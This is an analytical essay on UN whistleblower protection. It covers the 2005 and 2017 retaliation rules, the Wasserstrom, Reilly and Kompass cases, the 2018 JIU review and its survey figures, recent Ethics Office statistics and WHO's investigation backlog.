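- The staff member accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

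An engineer at a peacekeeping base would meet all three conditions in the following example. He discovers that a contractor is emptying the base's sewage into a river that villagers drink from, and he reports it to OIOS in March. By October nobody has replied and the dumping continues, so he sends his water samples to the host country's health ministry and asks for nothing in return.

Suppose the procurement officer sent the bid documents to a national anti-corruption agency three months after her report, and OIOS had told her in the second month that it was assessing the case and had secured copies of the files. She would have an arguable case on the first condition, because bid-rigging is a crime in many countries, and she would meet the third, because nobody has paid her. She would fail the second because OIOS had responded and secured the files, and her fear of the section chief does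 not help, since she did not have to report to him. The rule would not protect her from discipline for the disclosure, even if everything in the documents was true.

The six-month condition requires the UN to tell whistleblowers the status of their reports, but not to resolve them. The UN could keep this route closed by sending a letter every few months to say that a case is under review, even if it takes no action on the case.

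### James Wasserstrom and the limits of tribunal review

Kofi Annan introduced the first version of the rule in December 2005, after the oil-for-food scandal. James Wasserstrom relied on it two years later in Kosovo, where he headed the UN mission's unit for coordinating oversight of publicly owned companies.

Wasserstrom reported misconduct and cooperated with OIOS in the first half of 2007. According to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2014), he also signed an employment agreement that May with Kosovo's post and telecommunications company and Pristina airport, two of the companies he was supposed to oversee, without first seeking advice on whether this was a conflict of interest. The mission began investigating him. Officers seized his passport at the border and searched his car and home. The mission sealed his office and put up posters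 with his photograph at its entrances to keep him out. It also closed his unit and let his assignment end.

In July 2007 the Ethics Office found a prima facie case of retaliation. The UN put him on paid leave during the OIOS investigation, which took about nine months. OIOS called some of his treatment excessive but found no retaliation. It concluded that the mission had decided to close his unit before he cooperated with OIOS and had good reason to look into his new jobs. The Ethics Office accepted this conclusion within two weeks and told him that the rule provided for no further step.

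In 2012 the Dispute Tribunal ruled in Wasserstrom's favour, mainly over how the Ethics Office had handled his complaint. It found that the office had failed to review the OIOS report independently or to ask about inconsistencies between the report and its annexes. The following year the tribunal awarded him $50,000 for distress and humiliation, and another $15,000 towards his costs because the Secretary-General had persistently refused to obey its orders to disclose documents. But it did not find enough evidence that the mission had closed his unit or ended his assignment in retaliation.

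Both sides appealed, and in June 2014 the Appeals Tribunal ruled by two judges to one that the Dispute Tribunal should not have heard the case. UN tribunals can review only administrative decisions, which have direct legal consequences for a staff member's employment. The majority reasoned that the Ethics Office makes recommendations, which have no such consequences of their own. Wasserstrom could have challenged the closure of his unit, the end of his contract and the searches directly, and argued that retaliation was the motive, but he had never requested the internal review that has to come first. He lost the $50,000, although all three judges upheld the $15,000 in costs.

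Judge Mary Faherty dissented. She argued that the finding of no retaliation had ended Wasserstrom's complaint and barred him from every remedy under the rule, including reinstatement, so it clearly affected his employment. She also pointed out that the rule said staff "may" use the ordinary appeals procedure but did not make this a precondition.

Faherty's argument is more convincing for cases that the Ethics Office rejects. If the office finds retaliation, a manager has to respond and a tribunal can review the response, but a complainant whose case is rejected has no decision to appeal because no manager has anything to decide. The majority's alternative works only for staff who challenge the original decision in time, and someone who has just asked the Ethics Office for help may well wait for its answer before doing so. The Appeals Tribunal nevertheless took the same approach as the majority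 that year to a finding that there was no prima facie case, in the United Nations' *2014-UNAT-475, Gehr* (2014).

### The 2017 reform and its critics

Guterres's reform addressed several of the problems in Wasserstrom's case, though it also wrote the Appeals Tribunal's ruling into the rule.

| | 2005 rule | 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose misconduct staff can report | UN staff | UN staff, and anyone else whose wrongdoing would clearly harm the UN |
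| Prevention | Staff had to point to a specific act or threat of retaliation | OIOS and the Ethics Office can act on a risk |
| Meaning of retaliation | Harmful action because someone reported | Harmful action to punish, intimidate or injure someone because they reported |
| After the OIOS report | Ethics Office tells the complainant the outcome and makes recommendations | Ethics Office must first review the findings and documents independently |
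| Finding of no prima facie case | No second look | The alternate chair can review it |
| Access to tribunals | Staff can raise retaliation in an ordinary appeal | Staff can also contest what managers do with a recommendation, but not the recommendation |

The UN's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, said that the new policy met best practices and that staff and management had agreed to it, according to UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy*. He emphasized prevention, the wider range of wrongdoers the policy covered and the new right to a review. The UN would also tell complainants how it had disciplined those who retaliated against them. Guterres also wanted the Ethics Office to report directly to the General Assembly, which required member states' approval.

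One change that Dujarric did not list favours the organization. Under the 2005 rule, the UN had to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. It can now instead prove that it did not act to punish, intimidate or injure the whistleblower. A manager who moved someone out of a hostile team after a report, only to calm things down, now has a defence that the 2005 rule did not provide. That may be fair to the manager, but the whistleblower still loses the job because of the report.

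The Government Accountability Project's *UN Issues Strengthened but Insufficient Whistleblower Protection Policy* (2017) credited Guterres with giving whistleblowers a way back into the tribunals but objected that they still could not take retaliation cases to outside arbitration. US law made part of the country's UN contribution conditional on such access, so Congress would have to withhold money. The group also criticized the lack of relief for people already suffering reprisals and the continuing role of OIOS, which it accused of having helped subject whistleblowers to retaliation. Its criticism was based partly on the case of Anders Kompass, whom OIOS investigated after he passed on a report of sexual abuse by peacekeepers.

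Peter Gallo, a former OIOS investigator, went further and concluded that the new policy would have made no substantive difference to earlier whistleblowers. Wasserstrom's case largely supports him. The Ethics Office would now have to read the annexes to the OIOS report, which is a real improvement. But if it still found no retaliation, Wasserstrom could not ask for a second review, because that is available only when the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case, and it had found one in his. He also could not ask a tribunal to check whether the Ethics Office had read the annexes properly.

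Gallo's criticism is weaker when the Ethics Office upholds a complaint, because the complainant can now take a department head to the tribunal for ignoring the office's recommendation.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

Emma Reilly was a human rights officer at the UN human rights office in Geneva. In February 2013 she reported that colleagues were telling the Chinese government in advance whether particular activists would attend sessions of the Human Rights Council, the UN body where states debate human rights. She feared the Chinese authorities would use the information to intimidate activists and their families.

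The human rights office responded in a February 2017 press release that it confirmed names only once accreditation was formally under way, and only if it saw no obvious security risk. Council sessions are open, so participants' names eventually become public anyway. UN Watch, a campaign group often hostile to the UN, reported Reilly's testimony that the UN had said under oath in an earlier case that it had to hand over names every time. If she described that position correctly, the security check seems to have had no purpose.

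An activist who testified for Reilly said he announced his appearances only after a session, to give the authorities less opportunity to put pressure on his relatives. His brother was confined to his city from February to June 2019. The UN's lawyers did not seriously challenge this evidence, and the UN Dispute Tribunal found that nobody in the organization had ever investigated the practice. When the UN appointed a panel in 2019 to examine Reilly's complaints against two senior officials, the head of its management department left the names out of the panel's terms of reference.

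In June 2020 the same official told Reilly that she was not authorized to discuss her complaints with member states or the media. Reilly considered the order illegal and carried on. She wrote to representatives of the United States, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland and the European Union, gave at least ten interviews and posted or shared more than 300 tweets. In November 2021 the UN dismissed her for serious misconduct, with compensation in place of notice and half the usual termination payment.

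In November 2023, Judge Tibulya upheld the dismissal but found that section 4 protected the letters to governments and the EU. Reilly had reason to think the letters were necessary to avert a significant threat to activists' safety. She had reported the practice internally for years without a written answer, and there was no evidence that she had accepted any payment. The judge also rejected the UN's argument that the June 2020 order was decisive, because management cannot remove the protection by telling a whistleblower to stop.

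The judge thought that in her interviews and tweets Reilly was no longer reporting misconduct but campaigning to vilify the organization, accusing officials of complicity in genocide and calling for cuts to UN funding. That may describe much of what she published, but section 4 protects reports to any outside "entity or individual" and does not exclude journalists. The judgment leaves it unclear whether a single, factual interview would have been protected.

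The judge upheld the full penalty even though part of the charge no longer stood. She also found that the UN had breached Reilly's rights during the investigation. It had hired an investigator who had used a disciplinary inquiry to retaliate against someone, according to an earlier finding by an internal appeals board. The panel had also not interviewed any of Reilly's witnesses. Reilly herself had turned down eight invitations to be interviewed. The judge considered these breaches immaterial because the tribunal had itself heard the evidence the panel ignored.

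Reilly had meanwhile asked the Ethics Office for protection, first in 2016 over the names and again in 2019 over a transfer. She believed the transfer was punishment for reporting that a former deputy head of the human rights office had misrepresented her own academic qualifications. The Ethics Office found no prima facie case either time. But in July 2020 the head of ethics at the UN refugee agency, who reviewed the second request as alternate chair, concluded that Reilly had faced constant retaliation since 2013. He recommended that she be given a suitable permanently funded post, or that OIOS investigate if the human rights office disagreed.

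The head of the management department rejected his report. She argued that he had reopened matters the UN had already settled, proposed remedies before anyone had investigated, and failed to ask the administration for its side, as the rule requires. The director of the Ethics Office then suggested an investigator other than OIOS, but the department head refused that too. OIOS declined to investigate, saying there was no valid prima facie case. Reilly lost her protected status after another alternate chair reviewed the matter in June 2021. The Whistleblowing International Network (2021) complained about the loss in an open letter to Guterres that August.

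The Dispute Tribunal agreed to hear Reilly's challenge over the rejected report because the 2017 reform lets staff contest what the administration does with an ethics recommendation, according to the United Nations' *UNDT/2023/121, Reilly* (2023). She lost there and again on appeal, in the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), published that July. The appeal judges agreed that the report was too one-sided to rely on. They held that the final decision on remedies belonged to the Secretary-General, who had delegated it to the head of management, and that the administration had an implied power to disregard a reviewer who exceeded his mandate.

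She lost two other appeals that summer. In the United Nations' *2025-UNAT-1546, Emma Reilly* (2025), the judges upheld the closure of her harassment complaints and held that delay alone does not prove bias. In the United Nations' *2025-UNAT-1560, Emma Reilly* (2025), they found OIOS's refusal to investigate defensible and held that she could not contest the second alternate chair's findings because these were only recommendations. None of the three appeals concerned her dismissal.

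The alternate chair did not hear the administration's side, a serious flaw that gave the judges good reason not to enforce his report. But the official who set the report aside had also ordered Reilly to stop speaking out, and later decided to dismiss her. The tribunals found no conflict of interest in this. Their rulings also give the administration an advantage in the second review, because it can disregard a finding in the whistleblower's favour if it believes the reviewer went too far, while the whistleblower cannot challenge an unfavourable one in court.

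## How often staff report and how often they are protected

Wasserstrom and Reilly took their cases to the tribunals, which few whistleblowers do. The best evidence on everyone else comes from Cronin and Afifi's 2018 study for the JIU, the first to review whistleblower rules and practice across the whole UN system. Over a year, the two inspectors rated written policies, collected case figures, surveyed staff in 28 organizations and interviewed 408 people. They also studied the cases of 17 current and former employees who had reported misconduct or retaliation since 2012.

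### How the written policies scored

Twenty-three policies covered the 28 organizations, because some smaller bodies use the Secretariat's. With help from an expert at the Australian National University, the inspectors chose 22 indicators of a good policy and grouped them under five criteria:

- channels for reporting misconduct
- protection against retaliation
- support for people who report
- recording, review and investigation of reports
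- clarity of the policy

The inspectors found the indicator fully met in 295 of their 506 ratings (58.3 per cent). No organization met all five criteria. Organizations could contest their ratings, and the inspectors changed 175 in response, 155 of them upwards, so the marking was not especially harsh.

Every policy told staff where to report retaliation, but only three organizations had a clear, independent channel for allegations against both the executive head and the head of oversight: the refugee agency UNHCR, the agency for Palestinian refugees (UNRWA) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Most of the ethics and oversight staff the inspectors interviewed said they would not know how to handle such an allegation. When an investigation between 2012 and 2016 pointed to misconduct by an executive head, no disciplinary action followed.

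The officials who receive complaints often lacked full independence. About 45 per cent of ethics heads had no term limit, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of ombudsmen. Cronin and Afifi argue that relationships formed over a long tenure can impair an official's objectivity. At the UN's industrial development organization, the ethics officer was also the security coordinator. At the agencies for civil aviation, telecommunications and post, investigators generally needed the executive head's approval to open a case. Only WIPO and the population fund, UNFPA, met all the independence criteria.

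### What staff said in the survey

The staff survey ran in English and French from early November to mid-December 2017. It drew 15,862 respondents, roughly one in ten of the more than 150,000 people the organizations employed. Participation was voluntary. People with a bad experience have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about whistleblowing, which would inflate the figures for misconduct and retaliation. People who feared that someone could trace their answers may have stayed away, which would lower those figures. The percentages are therefore much weaker evidence about staff in general than about the respondents.

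Forty-five per cent of respondents had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, and 47 per cent of those had reported it. The inspectors compared this with an international survey of public and private employees, in which about a third had observed misconduct and 59 per cent of those had reported it. UN staff appear to witness misconduct more often and report it less often, but the gap may partly reflect who chose to answer.

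Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* mentions a separate, leaked UN staff survey from December 2017 in which a third of those polled were afraid to report misconduct, so fear of reporting does not seem to be a product of the JIU's sample.

People with more power were more likely to report misconduct. Among respondents who had witnessed it, 62.4 per cent of senior managers reported it, compared with 36.8 per cent of consultants, interns, volunteers and others without staff status. People without staff status made up about 45 per cent of the UN system's workforce, and fewer than half of the policies protected them. Women reported misconduct slightly less often than men and suffered retaliation more often when they did. Although most senior managers reported the misconduct they witnessed, 64 per cent of those who experienced retaliation did not report it.

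Respondents who had not reported misconduct could give more than one reason. The most common, at 66 per cent, was that they did not trust the organization to take meaningful action. Half said that the person involved was senior to them or influential, and 39 per cent feared retaliation. Better protection would therefore persuade only some of these respondents to report. Others would want to see that reports lead to action, which is why Cronin and Afifi recommended that each organization publish an annual account of its cases, with the allegations, findings and penalties but no names.

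No internal channel satisfied more than half of the people who used it to report misconduct. The ethics and oversight offices each satisfied only 29 per cent of those who brought them retaliation complaints. Some 62 per cent of those who took a retaliation complaint outside the organization were satisfied, but that figure is based on only about 20 people.

### The survey applied to 100 employees

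According to Cronin and Afifi, 12.8 per cent of respondents who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation said they suffered retaliation for it. Of those, 40 per cent reported the retaliation.

In an office of 100 people, 45 would witness misconduct over five years; 21 of them would report it and 24 would not. If 12.8 per cent of the 21 suffered retaliation, about three people would be affected, and one of them would report the retaliation. The calculation assumes that the respondents are typical of all staff and that they correctly judged what they saw and what others did to them. It also leaves out anyone who helped with an audit or investigation but did not report misconduct.

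The inspectors' other figures suggest that this is too low. The inspectors state that 760 respondents reported retaliation. If those 760 were 40 per cent of the people affected, 1,900 respondents suffered it, which is 12.8 per cent of about 14,800 people. Only about 3,350 respondents had reported misconduct, so the 12.8 per cent looks like a share of nearly everyone who answered the survey. That would mean about 13 victims of retaliation in an office of 100.

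| Of 100 employees | If 12.8% is a share of those who reported misconduct | If 12.8% is a share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Witness misconduct | 45 | 45 |
| Report it | 21 | 21 |
| Suffer retaliation | 3 | 13 |
| Report the retaliation | 1 | 5 |

The right-hand column implies that reporting misconduct at the UN is much riskier than the published percentage suggests. How much riskier depends on how many of the retaliation victims had only helped with an audit or investigation. In the international survey, 33 per cent of private employees and 41 per cent of public employees who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. If the true UN figure were 12.8 per cent, whistleblowers would be far safer in the UN system than in an ordinary workplace, which would be surprising given the rest of the review.

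### Why so few formal complaints succeed

Staff made 278 formal complaints of retaliation between 2012 and 2016. Ethics offices or their equivalents found a prima facie case in 62 of them. Investigators substantiated 20 complaints, or 7 per cent of the total. Organizations gave complainants temporary or permanent protection in 34 cases.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the survey. About a quarter of the 760 respondents who reported retaliation (nearly 200 people) said they had told an ethics office. Only one employee in ten answered the survey, so if respondents were representative, close to 2,000 people across the system would have told an ethics office about retaliation, several times the number of formal complaints. Either victims of retaliation were far more likely than their colleagues to answer the survey, or many of them spoke to an ethics office without filing a complaint.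 Both explanations are plausible. If the first is correct, the figures in the right-hand column of the table are too high.

One possible explanation for the low success rate is that many complaints were weak. An employee may sincerely see a bad appraisal as retaliation even though the manager did not know about the report, and some complainants had never made a report that the rules protect. Malicious complaints explain little, because oversight and ethics staff told the inspectors that they rarely confirmed that a complaint was malicious.

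The test may also have been too hard to meet at the start. A prima facie case requires information showing that the report and the harm were more likely than not connected. Ethics offices typically decided this using only the information they had received, and complainants can seldom obtain a manager's emails. Medium-sized organizations found a prima facie case in 41 per cent of complaints and large ones in 20 per cent, while the seven small organizations that received complaints found none. Differences in the strength of the complaints seem unlikely to explain all of the variation, although the small organizations may have had few complaints.

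Complaints that fail at the later stage most likely fail because they are poorly investigated. In 17 of the 23 policies, as in the Secretariat's, the burden of proof moves to the organization at that stage, so most complaints should succeed unless the organization has good records showing a legitimate reason for its actions. Yet 30 of the 50 investigations that reached a conclusion did not substantiate the complaint.

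Most oversight offices told Cronin and Afifi that they investigated retaliation the same way as other misconduct, and adjusted their reports only if the ethics office asked them to. In some organizations, staff said the reversed burden of proof was in the policy only because someone had copied it from another organization. When investigators ignore this rule, the complainant has to prove the manager's motive.

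### What the tribunal results show

According to the JIU, complainants won 14 of the 21 retaliation-related cases that the ILO's Administrative Tribunal decided between 2012 and 2016. All 21 came from organizations where staff could not ask an independent outsider to review a finding of no prima facie case. Cronin and Afifi took the result as evidence that these organizations need such a review.

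The tribunal's rulings show that employers sometimes made wrong decisions that internal procedures failed to correct, but not that two-thirds of retaliation complaints are justified. Going to a tribunal takes time and persistence, so people with weak cases are more likely to give up first. The inspectors also counted every case that mentioned retaliation, even as a secondary allegation, so a complainant may have won because the organization broke its own procedures rather than because it retaliated.

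There are also too few cases to show that independent review explains the gap between the two tribunals. At the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears cases from staff of organizations that mostly have such a review, complainants won 47 per cent of about 17 cases. The gap could easily be due to chance, and the two tribunals apply different rules. On appeal, the UN Appeals Tribunal ruled for the complainant in only five of 31 cases.

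### Reporting on superiors

In the survey, 60.4 per cent of respondents said that reporting a superior would harm their career or appraisal, or that they were unsure whether it would. The 17 individual cases suggest that they had reason to worry. All but one of the people who reported someone senior to them suffered retaliation, and more than half left or had their contracts terminated. Of the three who reported someone at their own level or below, one suffered serious retaliation, and all three kept their jobs.

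In one case, an executive head threatened not to renew an employee's contract unless the employee dropped a complaint that would have embarrassed the organization. In another, the executive head wanted to deal with allegations personally, and an employee was pressured to reveal who had made them. Organizations arranged to protect only three of the 17 employees against retaliation, and met their own deadlines for reviewing and investigating retaliation in only one case.

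The 17 cases are not a representative sample. The inspectors asked ethics offices to forward an invitation to people who had used their services, and other complainants approached the JIU themselves. To protect the complainants' identities, the inspectors did not check their accounts with the organizations. The cases show how retaliation against someone who reports a superior can happen, but they can't be used to estimate its frequency.

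### Disagreement without misconduct

Nearly a quarter of the 17 cases began when an employee voiced disagreement with a policy or decision, which the inspectors call respectful dissent. All of these employees described severe retaliation, such as blacklisting, harassment or a bad-faith investigation. Most of the cases reached member states or the media, and half ended in resignation and litigation.

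The rules against retaliation do not cover staff who are punished for professional disagreement rather than for reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer at a technical agency argues that a draft safety standard is too lax, and her director overrules her and then stops giving her serious work. The director broke no rule by overruling her, so the engineer had no misconduct to report. Without a protected activity, such as reporting misconduct, an ethics office cannot find a prima facie case of retaliation, however obvious the connection between her objection and her treatment. She could complain of abuse of authority, but it is hard to prove that she was left out of projects, and the complaint may strengthen her reputation as a troublemaker.

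The rule excludes dissent for a good reason. If every objection were protected, a manager could hardly take an unwelcome decision about anyone who had ever disagreed with them. Cronin and Afifi recommended meetings and other forums where staff can disagree openly, and did not propose extending the rule to dissent. They praised one such forum, "HardTalks", at the UN human rights office, where Reilly worked. These forums depend on the goodwill of the leaders whom staff want to criticize. In the survey, only half of respondents agreed, even partly, that they could disagree with a decision without fear of retaliation.

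### The organizations' reply

The organizations answered in December 2018 through the Chief Executives Board, which brings together the executive heads of the UN system. They welcomed the review and accepted many of its recommendations at least in part, but called the JIU's indicators "arguable benchmarks" that did not suit every organization. They also said that most ethics offices had only one to four staff, and that employees did not need to know in advance where to report misconduct if they could easily find out.

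Their sharpest criticism was that the review gave significant weight to the 17 complainants, whose claims organizations had examined in detail and found without merit. In a letter, the Joint Inspection Unit (2019) asked the board to correct this and stated that every recommendation rested on at least two sources of data and none depended on the 17 cases. The inspectors also objected to any suggestion that they had revealed who the 17 were. On the ratings, they noted that organizations had been able to comment twice.

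The inspectors are more persuasive than their critics about the recommendations, most of which would make sense even without the 17 cases. An organization that did not know who the complainants were could not know that their claims had failed, although ethics offices may have guessed some of the names. The criticism is stronger against the findings on superiors and dissent, which rely heavily on unverified accounts.

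In its reply, the Secretariat also noted that the UN Charter has no express provision for investigating allegations against the Secretary-General, and said the question had not arisen in practice.

### The Secretariat's figures since 2021

The UN Ethics Office's latest figures, for 2025, cover mainly the Secretariat, so they are not directly comparable with the JIU's system-wide totals.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
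|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
| First assessments completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Prima facie cases found | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation established after investigation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Enquiries more than doubled in four years. Retaliation may have become more common, but staff may also know the office better, and some who lost their posts in the 2025 budget cuts may have suspected retaliation.

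The success rate has barely changed. Over the five years, the office found a prima facie case in 17 per cent of the complaints it assessed and established retaliation in 14 cases, or about 6 per cent. Complaints that reach investigators now seem to succeed somewhat more often. In 2025, the office received ten investigation reports and found retaliation in five of those cases.

The Ethics Office met its 30-day limit for every first assessment it completed in 2025, but at the end of the year it had another 23 in progress, up from five a year earlier.

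It has also begun to act before retaliation happens, as Cronin and Afifi recommended. OIOS referred ten people at risk to the Ethics Office in 2025, and none in 2021 or 2022. Ten is still very few compared with the hundreds of misconduct reports OIOS receives each year, though OIOS can refer whistleblowers only with their consent.

Second reviews give some idea of how reliable first assessments are. In 2025 the head of the Secretariat's Ethics Office, who chairs the Ethics Panel, reviewed ten decisions by the ethics offices of other UN bodies and overturned four. The alternate chairs upheld 17 of the Secretariat's own decisions and overturned two. People who ask for a second review may have stronger cases than those who accept a rejection, but four reversals out of ten are still too many to assume that complaints fail mainly because they are weak.

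Small ethics offices are still vulnerable to staff departures. According to UN Women (2026), its ethics office had two people in early 2025, an adviser and an analyst on a temporary contract. The adviser, who was also alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, left on 1 July, while management was still reviewing how to organize the office. An ethics office can have a lot of work even when it receives few retaliation complaints. UNFPA (2026) reports that its ethics office received 11 formal requests for protection in 2025 and gave advice on 703 other matters.

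### The backlog at the World Health Organization

The JIU rated WHO's policy well for clarity. Only WHO and the UN's AIDS programme had policies that explained the rules with examples and were available in all six official UN languages. But a clear policy does not ensure that investigators deal with complaints promptly.

WHO had 361 open cases of alleged sexual misconduct, harassment and other abusive conduct at the end of August 2026, according to *'Zero Tolerance', 361 Open Cases* (Fletcher, 2026). Investigators opened 37 cases that month and closed 25. The queue therefore grew by 12 from about 350, an increase of roughly 3 per cent rather than the 25 per cent Fletcher reports. The size of the queue is more worrying than its growth in one month, because at August's rate of closure investigators would need more than 14 months to clear it even if nobody made another complaint.

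WHO set a target of 120 days per investigation after a scandal over sexual abuse by its staff and contractors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An internal audit review found that cases in 2025 ran months over that limit. Errors in the trend data on WHO's public dashboard make it harder to tell whether complaints are rising. In October, WHO added a note about the errors but did not explain them.

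Few of the cases have led to punishment so far. Using WHO's records, Kieran Bligh, a global health researcher at George Washington University, counted six in 2026 that ended in a substantiated disciplinary decision. Four concerned senior staff, and WHO dismissed none of them. The penalties may have been right for what those four did, but staff who already doubt that a report will lead to action are unlikely to find these outcomes reassuring.

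These complaints are about abuse, not retaliation, but delay exposes the people who made them to retaliation for longer. The oversight office's director, Lisa McClennon, retired recently, and the office has an acting head while WHO recruits a successor. Bligh and other critics want WHO's 34-member Executive Board to supervise the selection more closely. WHO is also choosing a new director-general, and according to Fletcher, only one of the seven contenders has publicly addressed the backlog.

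## The Anders Kompass affair

In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish official who directed field operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats a confidential UN document. It contained interviews with boys in the Central African Republic who had described sexual abuse by soldiers, most of them French. France sent investigators within days. Less than eight months later the UN asked Kompass to resign, and when he refused, it suspended him and put him under investigation.

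The case is unusually well documented because Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, appointed three outsiders to examine it and gave them access to UN records and to staff of any rank. They were Marie Deschamps, a former justice of Canada's Supreme Court; Hassan Jallow, prosecutor of the UN tribunal for Rwanda; and Yasmin Sooka, a South African human rights lawyer. Their findings came out in December 2015 as the United Nations' *Independent Review Report* (2015) and again as a General Assembly document, the United Nations' *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016).

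### The interviews in Bangui

The French troops of Operation Sangaris had the Security Council's authorization but were not under UN command. The UN's own peacekeeping mission was just starting work. In May 2014 one of its human rights officers, on a temporary posting, learned from a local charity that soldiers were abusing children at M'Poko, a camp for displaced people near the airport in Bangui, the capital. Over the next few weeks she and UNICEF staff interviewed six boys aged between 8 and 13. The boys said soldiers had given children small amounts of food or cash in exchange for sexual acts. Some could name soldiers or describe their tattoos. The boys also mentioned other victims, and one said the abuse was continuing.

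The officer says that in May she warned several senior French officers, without identifying the boys, and suggested stronger patrols at the checkpoints. She kept no record of the conversation, and the French army does not seem to have reacted.

Her superior, the head of the mission's human rights section, worried about the politics. His section had reported abuses by Chadian troops in March, and Chad had withdrawn its contingent from the country. This time he put the boys' accounts into broader reports on abuses by several foreign forces, where they attracted little attention. He also warned Babacar Gaye, the head of the mission, that the matter was sensitive. Gaye received the allegations by email on 1 June and heard about them again at least twice in July. He did not tell the French commanders or the French ambassador. In August he asked for a cable to his superiors in New York, but nobody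 sent it.

The boys got almost no help. UNICEF referred them to another local charity, which told UNICEF that the boys were receiving medical care, but the charity had held only one two-hour session with nine children, mostly to interview them and fill in forms, and had not assessed their medical needs. UNICEF found the boys and moved them to safe housing only in May 2015, after the story had reached the press.

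### How the notes reached France

On 26 June 2014 the officer sent her superior six pages of interview notes that named victims, witnesses and UN colleagues. She also sent a copy to a colleague in Geneva without telling her superior. That colleague passed the notes on, remarking that the mission's human rights section often did not share its reports with headquarters. Kompass had the notes by mid-July.

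Kompass told France's deputy ambassador in Geneva about the allegations on 23 July. The diplomat asked for a copy of the notes, and Kompass gave him one without removing the names. On 30 July the French ambassador thanked Kompass in writing and said that France had referred the matter to its judicial authorities. French investigators were in Bangui from 1 August.

Kompass was open with his superiors about this, though not completely. When the head of the human rights section in Bangui wrote to him about it, he confirmed that he had informed France "orally and informally" but did not mention the notes. Two days later, on 7 August, he told his supervisor, Flavia Pansieri, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, and gave her a copy of the notes. The UN's lawyers later called this conversation a disputed fact, but the panel accepted that it took place. Pansieri seems to have forgotten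 it, which the panel took as a sign that she had seen nothing wrong in what he did. Many other officials in Geneva and Bangui also knew by early August, and none of them asked for an investigation.

The French investigators got little cooperation from the UN. When they asked to interview the human rights officer, the UN's legal office asserted her immunity and asked for written questions instead. It then told her not to give details of witnesses, places or events, although it knew that France already had the full notes. Ban waived her immunity in July 2015, almost a year after the investigators had arrived. The panel thought the delay might have deprived the investigators of evidence.

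### How the offices came to act together

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat, became High Commissioner for Human Rights in September 2014. He soon suspected Kompass of a different leak. In October his office asked OIOS to find out whether Kompass had disclosed internal discussions to another member state, and the head of OIOS, Carman Lapointe, approved an investigation the next day. Some officials believed that Kompass wanted that state's support for a promotion. OIOS closed the case in June 2015 without finding misconduct.

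Zeid had heard in the autumn of 2014 that France had the interview notes, but did not ask who had supplied them. On 6 March 2015 he learned that Kompass had. On 10 March he learned that the OIOS investigation into the other leak would probably fail. The next day he asked Pansieri to speak to Kompass, and on 12 March she told Kompass that Zeid wanted his resignation. Kompass refused, saying he had acted to stop the abuse.

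Zeid then sought advice from colleagues at the Secretary-General's retreat in Turin. Ban's chief of staff, Susana Malcorra, asked several of them to attend a meeting on 20 March but did not go herself. Zeid and Pansieri attended with Zeid's other deputy, the head of human resources, Lapointe from OIOS and Joan Dubinsky, the director of the Ethics Office.

Lapointe's office might later have to investigate Kompass, and Dubinsky's might have to assess a retaliation complaint from him. Yet before any case had been opened, both heard about the matter from Zeid, the likely complainant against Kompass, without Kompass present. Zeid also wrongly told them that the events had happened in Mali.

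The group agreed to collect written statements from Zeid, Pansieri, Kompass and the human rights officer. The statements went to Dubinsky, so her office, which advises staff in confidence, was now gathering material for a possible disciplinary case. She found that the accounts did not match. Several of the officials, including Zeid and Lapointe, met again on 8 April. The next day Dubinsky suggested asking Kompass to explain his decision. By then Zeid had asked OIOS for a formal investigation, and Lapointe had ordered one within hours.

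OIOS normally screens a complaint first. The deputy head of its investigations division makes a recommendation, and the division's director decides whether to investigate. Lapointe skipped both steps. She had done this on only a few occasions, and two of them concerned Kompass. The panel thought that she had failed to ask some obvious questions:

- Why was this a "leak" when the French ambassador had acknowledged the notes in an official letter to the UN?
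- Did the human rights office's own policies allow Kompass to share them?
- Why had the matter become urgent after more than seven months?

The director of investigations, Michael Stefanovic, therefore received an instruction rather than a complaint to assess. Kompass's lawyers later told the UN Dispute Tribunal that Stefanovic had accused Lapointe of acting as an accomplice of other senior officials and had withdrawn from the case. The panel does not describe his objections, but it received many submissions about deep divisions within OIOS, some of which predated the case. A woman who had worked for Stefanovic later gave evidence to the tribunal that OIOS had targeted her for having worked for him.

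The formal protections for the head of OIOS did not help here because nobody forced Lapointe to do anything. She attended meetings she could have declined and then did what a colleague of equal rank asked.

### The suspension and the two tribunal orders

On 17 April 2015 the UN's Geneva office placed Kompass on leave with full pay. Zeid had requested this in a letter, citing an "unacceptable risk" that Kompass would destroy evidence, though OIOS saw no such risk. In the same letter, Zeid asked the office to wait a week because he would be travelling.

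Kompass went to the Dispute Tribunal on 29 April, the day the *Guardian* broke the story. Judge Thomas Laker lifted the suspension on 5 May, in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on an Application for Suspension of Action* (2015). He doubted that the acting head of the Geneva office had any authority to suspend staff of the human rights office, which was a separate body. He also doubted the stated reason, that Kompass might destroy evidence, because Kompass admitted giving France the information and had already had more than a month to destroy evidence since Pansieri asked him to resign.

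The UN's lawyers had a stronger argument that Kompass might influence witnesses. He supervised staff in the field, and the officer who wrote the notes had said she feared "problems" because of the reporting lines. Laker found no sign that Kompass meant to influence anyone, and pointed out that he could telephone a witness just as easily while on leave. The UN withdrew the suspension nine days later. The order did not settle whether Kompass had been right to share the notes, because at that stage he only had to raise serious doubts about the suspension.

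Kompass was less successful against the investigation itself. In July OIOS called him to an interview, and he asked the tribunal to halt the process until the panel had reported. Laker refused in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on a Motion for Interim Measures* (2015). Under the Appeals Tribunal's case law, opening an investigation is only a preparatory step, which staff cannot challenge. Laker accepted that an obvious and fundamental flaw might justify an exception, but found no such flaw.

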